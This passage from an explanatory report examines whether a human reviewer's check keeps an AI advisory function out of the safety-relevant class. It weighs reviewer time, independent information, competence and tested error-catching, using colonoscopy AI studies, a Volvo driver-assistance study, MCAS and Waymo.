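The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a decline only in the Polish study. However, in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, doctors maintained their unassisted detection rates after AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of examination quality. That study covered only six doctors, but it suggests that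 an assistant can teach a skill as well as replace it.

### Whether a human check keeps a function out of the safety class

Developers often argue that an advisory function is not safety-relevant because a person makes the final decision, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a program recommends replacing a pump bearing next week, and a mechanic measures the vibration and opens the pump before deciding. If the mechanic would do the same inspection without the program, bad advice wastes an hour of work and a missed warning does no harm.

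The argument is much weaker if preventing the harm depends on the person's check. The person then performs part of a safety function, and the advice affects how well they do it, as it would for operators using the hydrogen-leak forecaster. Calling the program "advisory" does not change this. A developer who relies on the check should have to show that the person has enough time, independent information and competence, and a record of catching errors.

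The available time depends on what people are doing when the error occurs. In group C of the Volvo study, a spell of distracting activity with Pilot Assist lasted 18 to 19 seconds on average. At the study's average speed of 62 miles per hour, the car travels about 500 metres in that time. The drivers may have glanced up during these spells, but analysts can't assume that they were always ready to take over.

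Information is independent if it lets a person discover the assistant's error without relying on the same source as the assistant. A source that a language model has selected to support its answer is not independent of the model. In a colonoscopy, the doctor and the program use the same video, so neither can find a polyp that the camera never shows. The doctor can turn the camera to look behind a fold, but won't if they have already taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is there.

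To be competent, people must be able to do the task without the assistant, under the conditions in which it might fail. Regular unassisted practice seems sensible, but if AI did cause the Polish drop, working without AI on alternate days was not enough to prevent that drop. A hospital should therefore measure unassisted performance instead of assuming that practice has preserved it.

A reviewer's record of catching errors is the hardest to establish from ordinary use. If a program is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time. A hospital could insert known errors into the work being reviewed, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients. If a reviewer catches all of 29 typical errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors. The test should come without warning during normal work, because people who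 expect errors will look harder for them.

One test at the start is not enough, because the drivers in groups A and B changed their behaviour within a month. Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would quickly counter MCAS shows how much can depend on a prediction about people that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. Reviewers need new tests after they have had time to trust the assistant, and again whenever an update makes it more accurate, because they then have fewer errors to practise catching.

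If people cannot meet these conditions, the developer can make the function reliable enough that safety does not depend on them checking it. Driverless cars have to work this way because nobody is at the wheel to correct them, so Waymo could not have classified its driving software as a convenience rather than a safety function. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than human drivers'.
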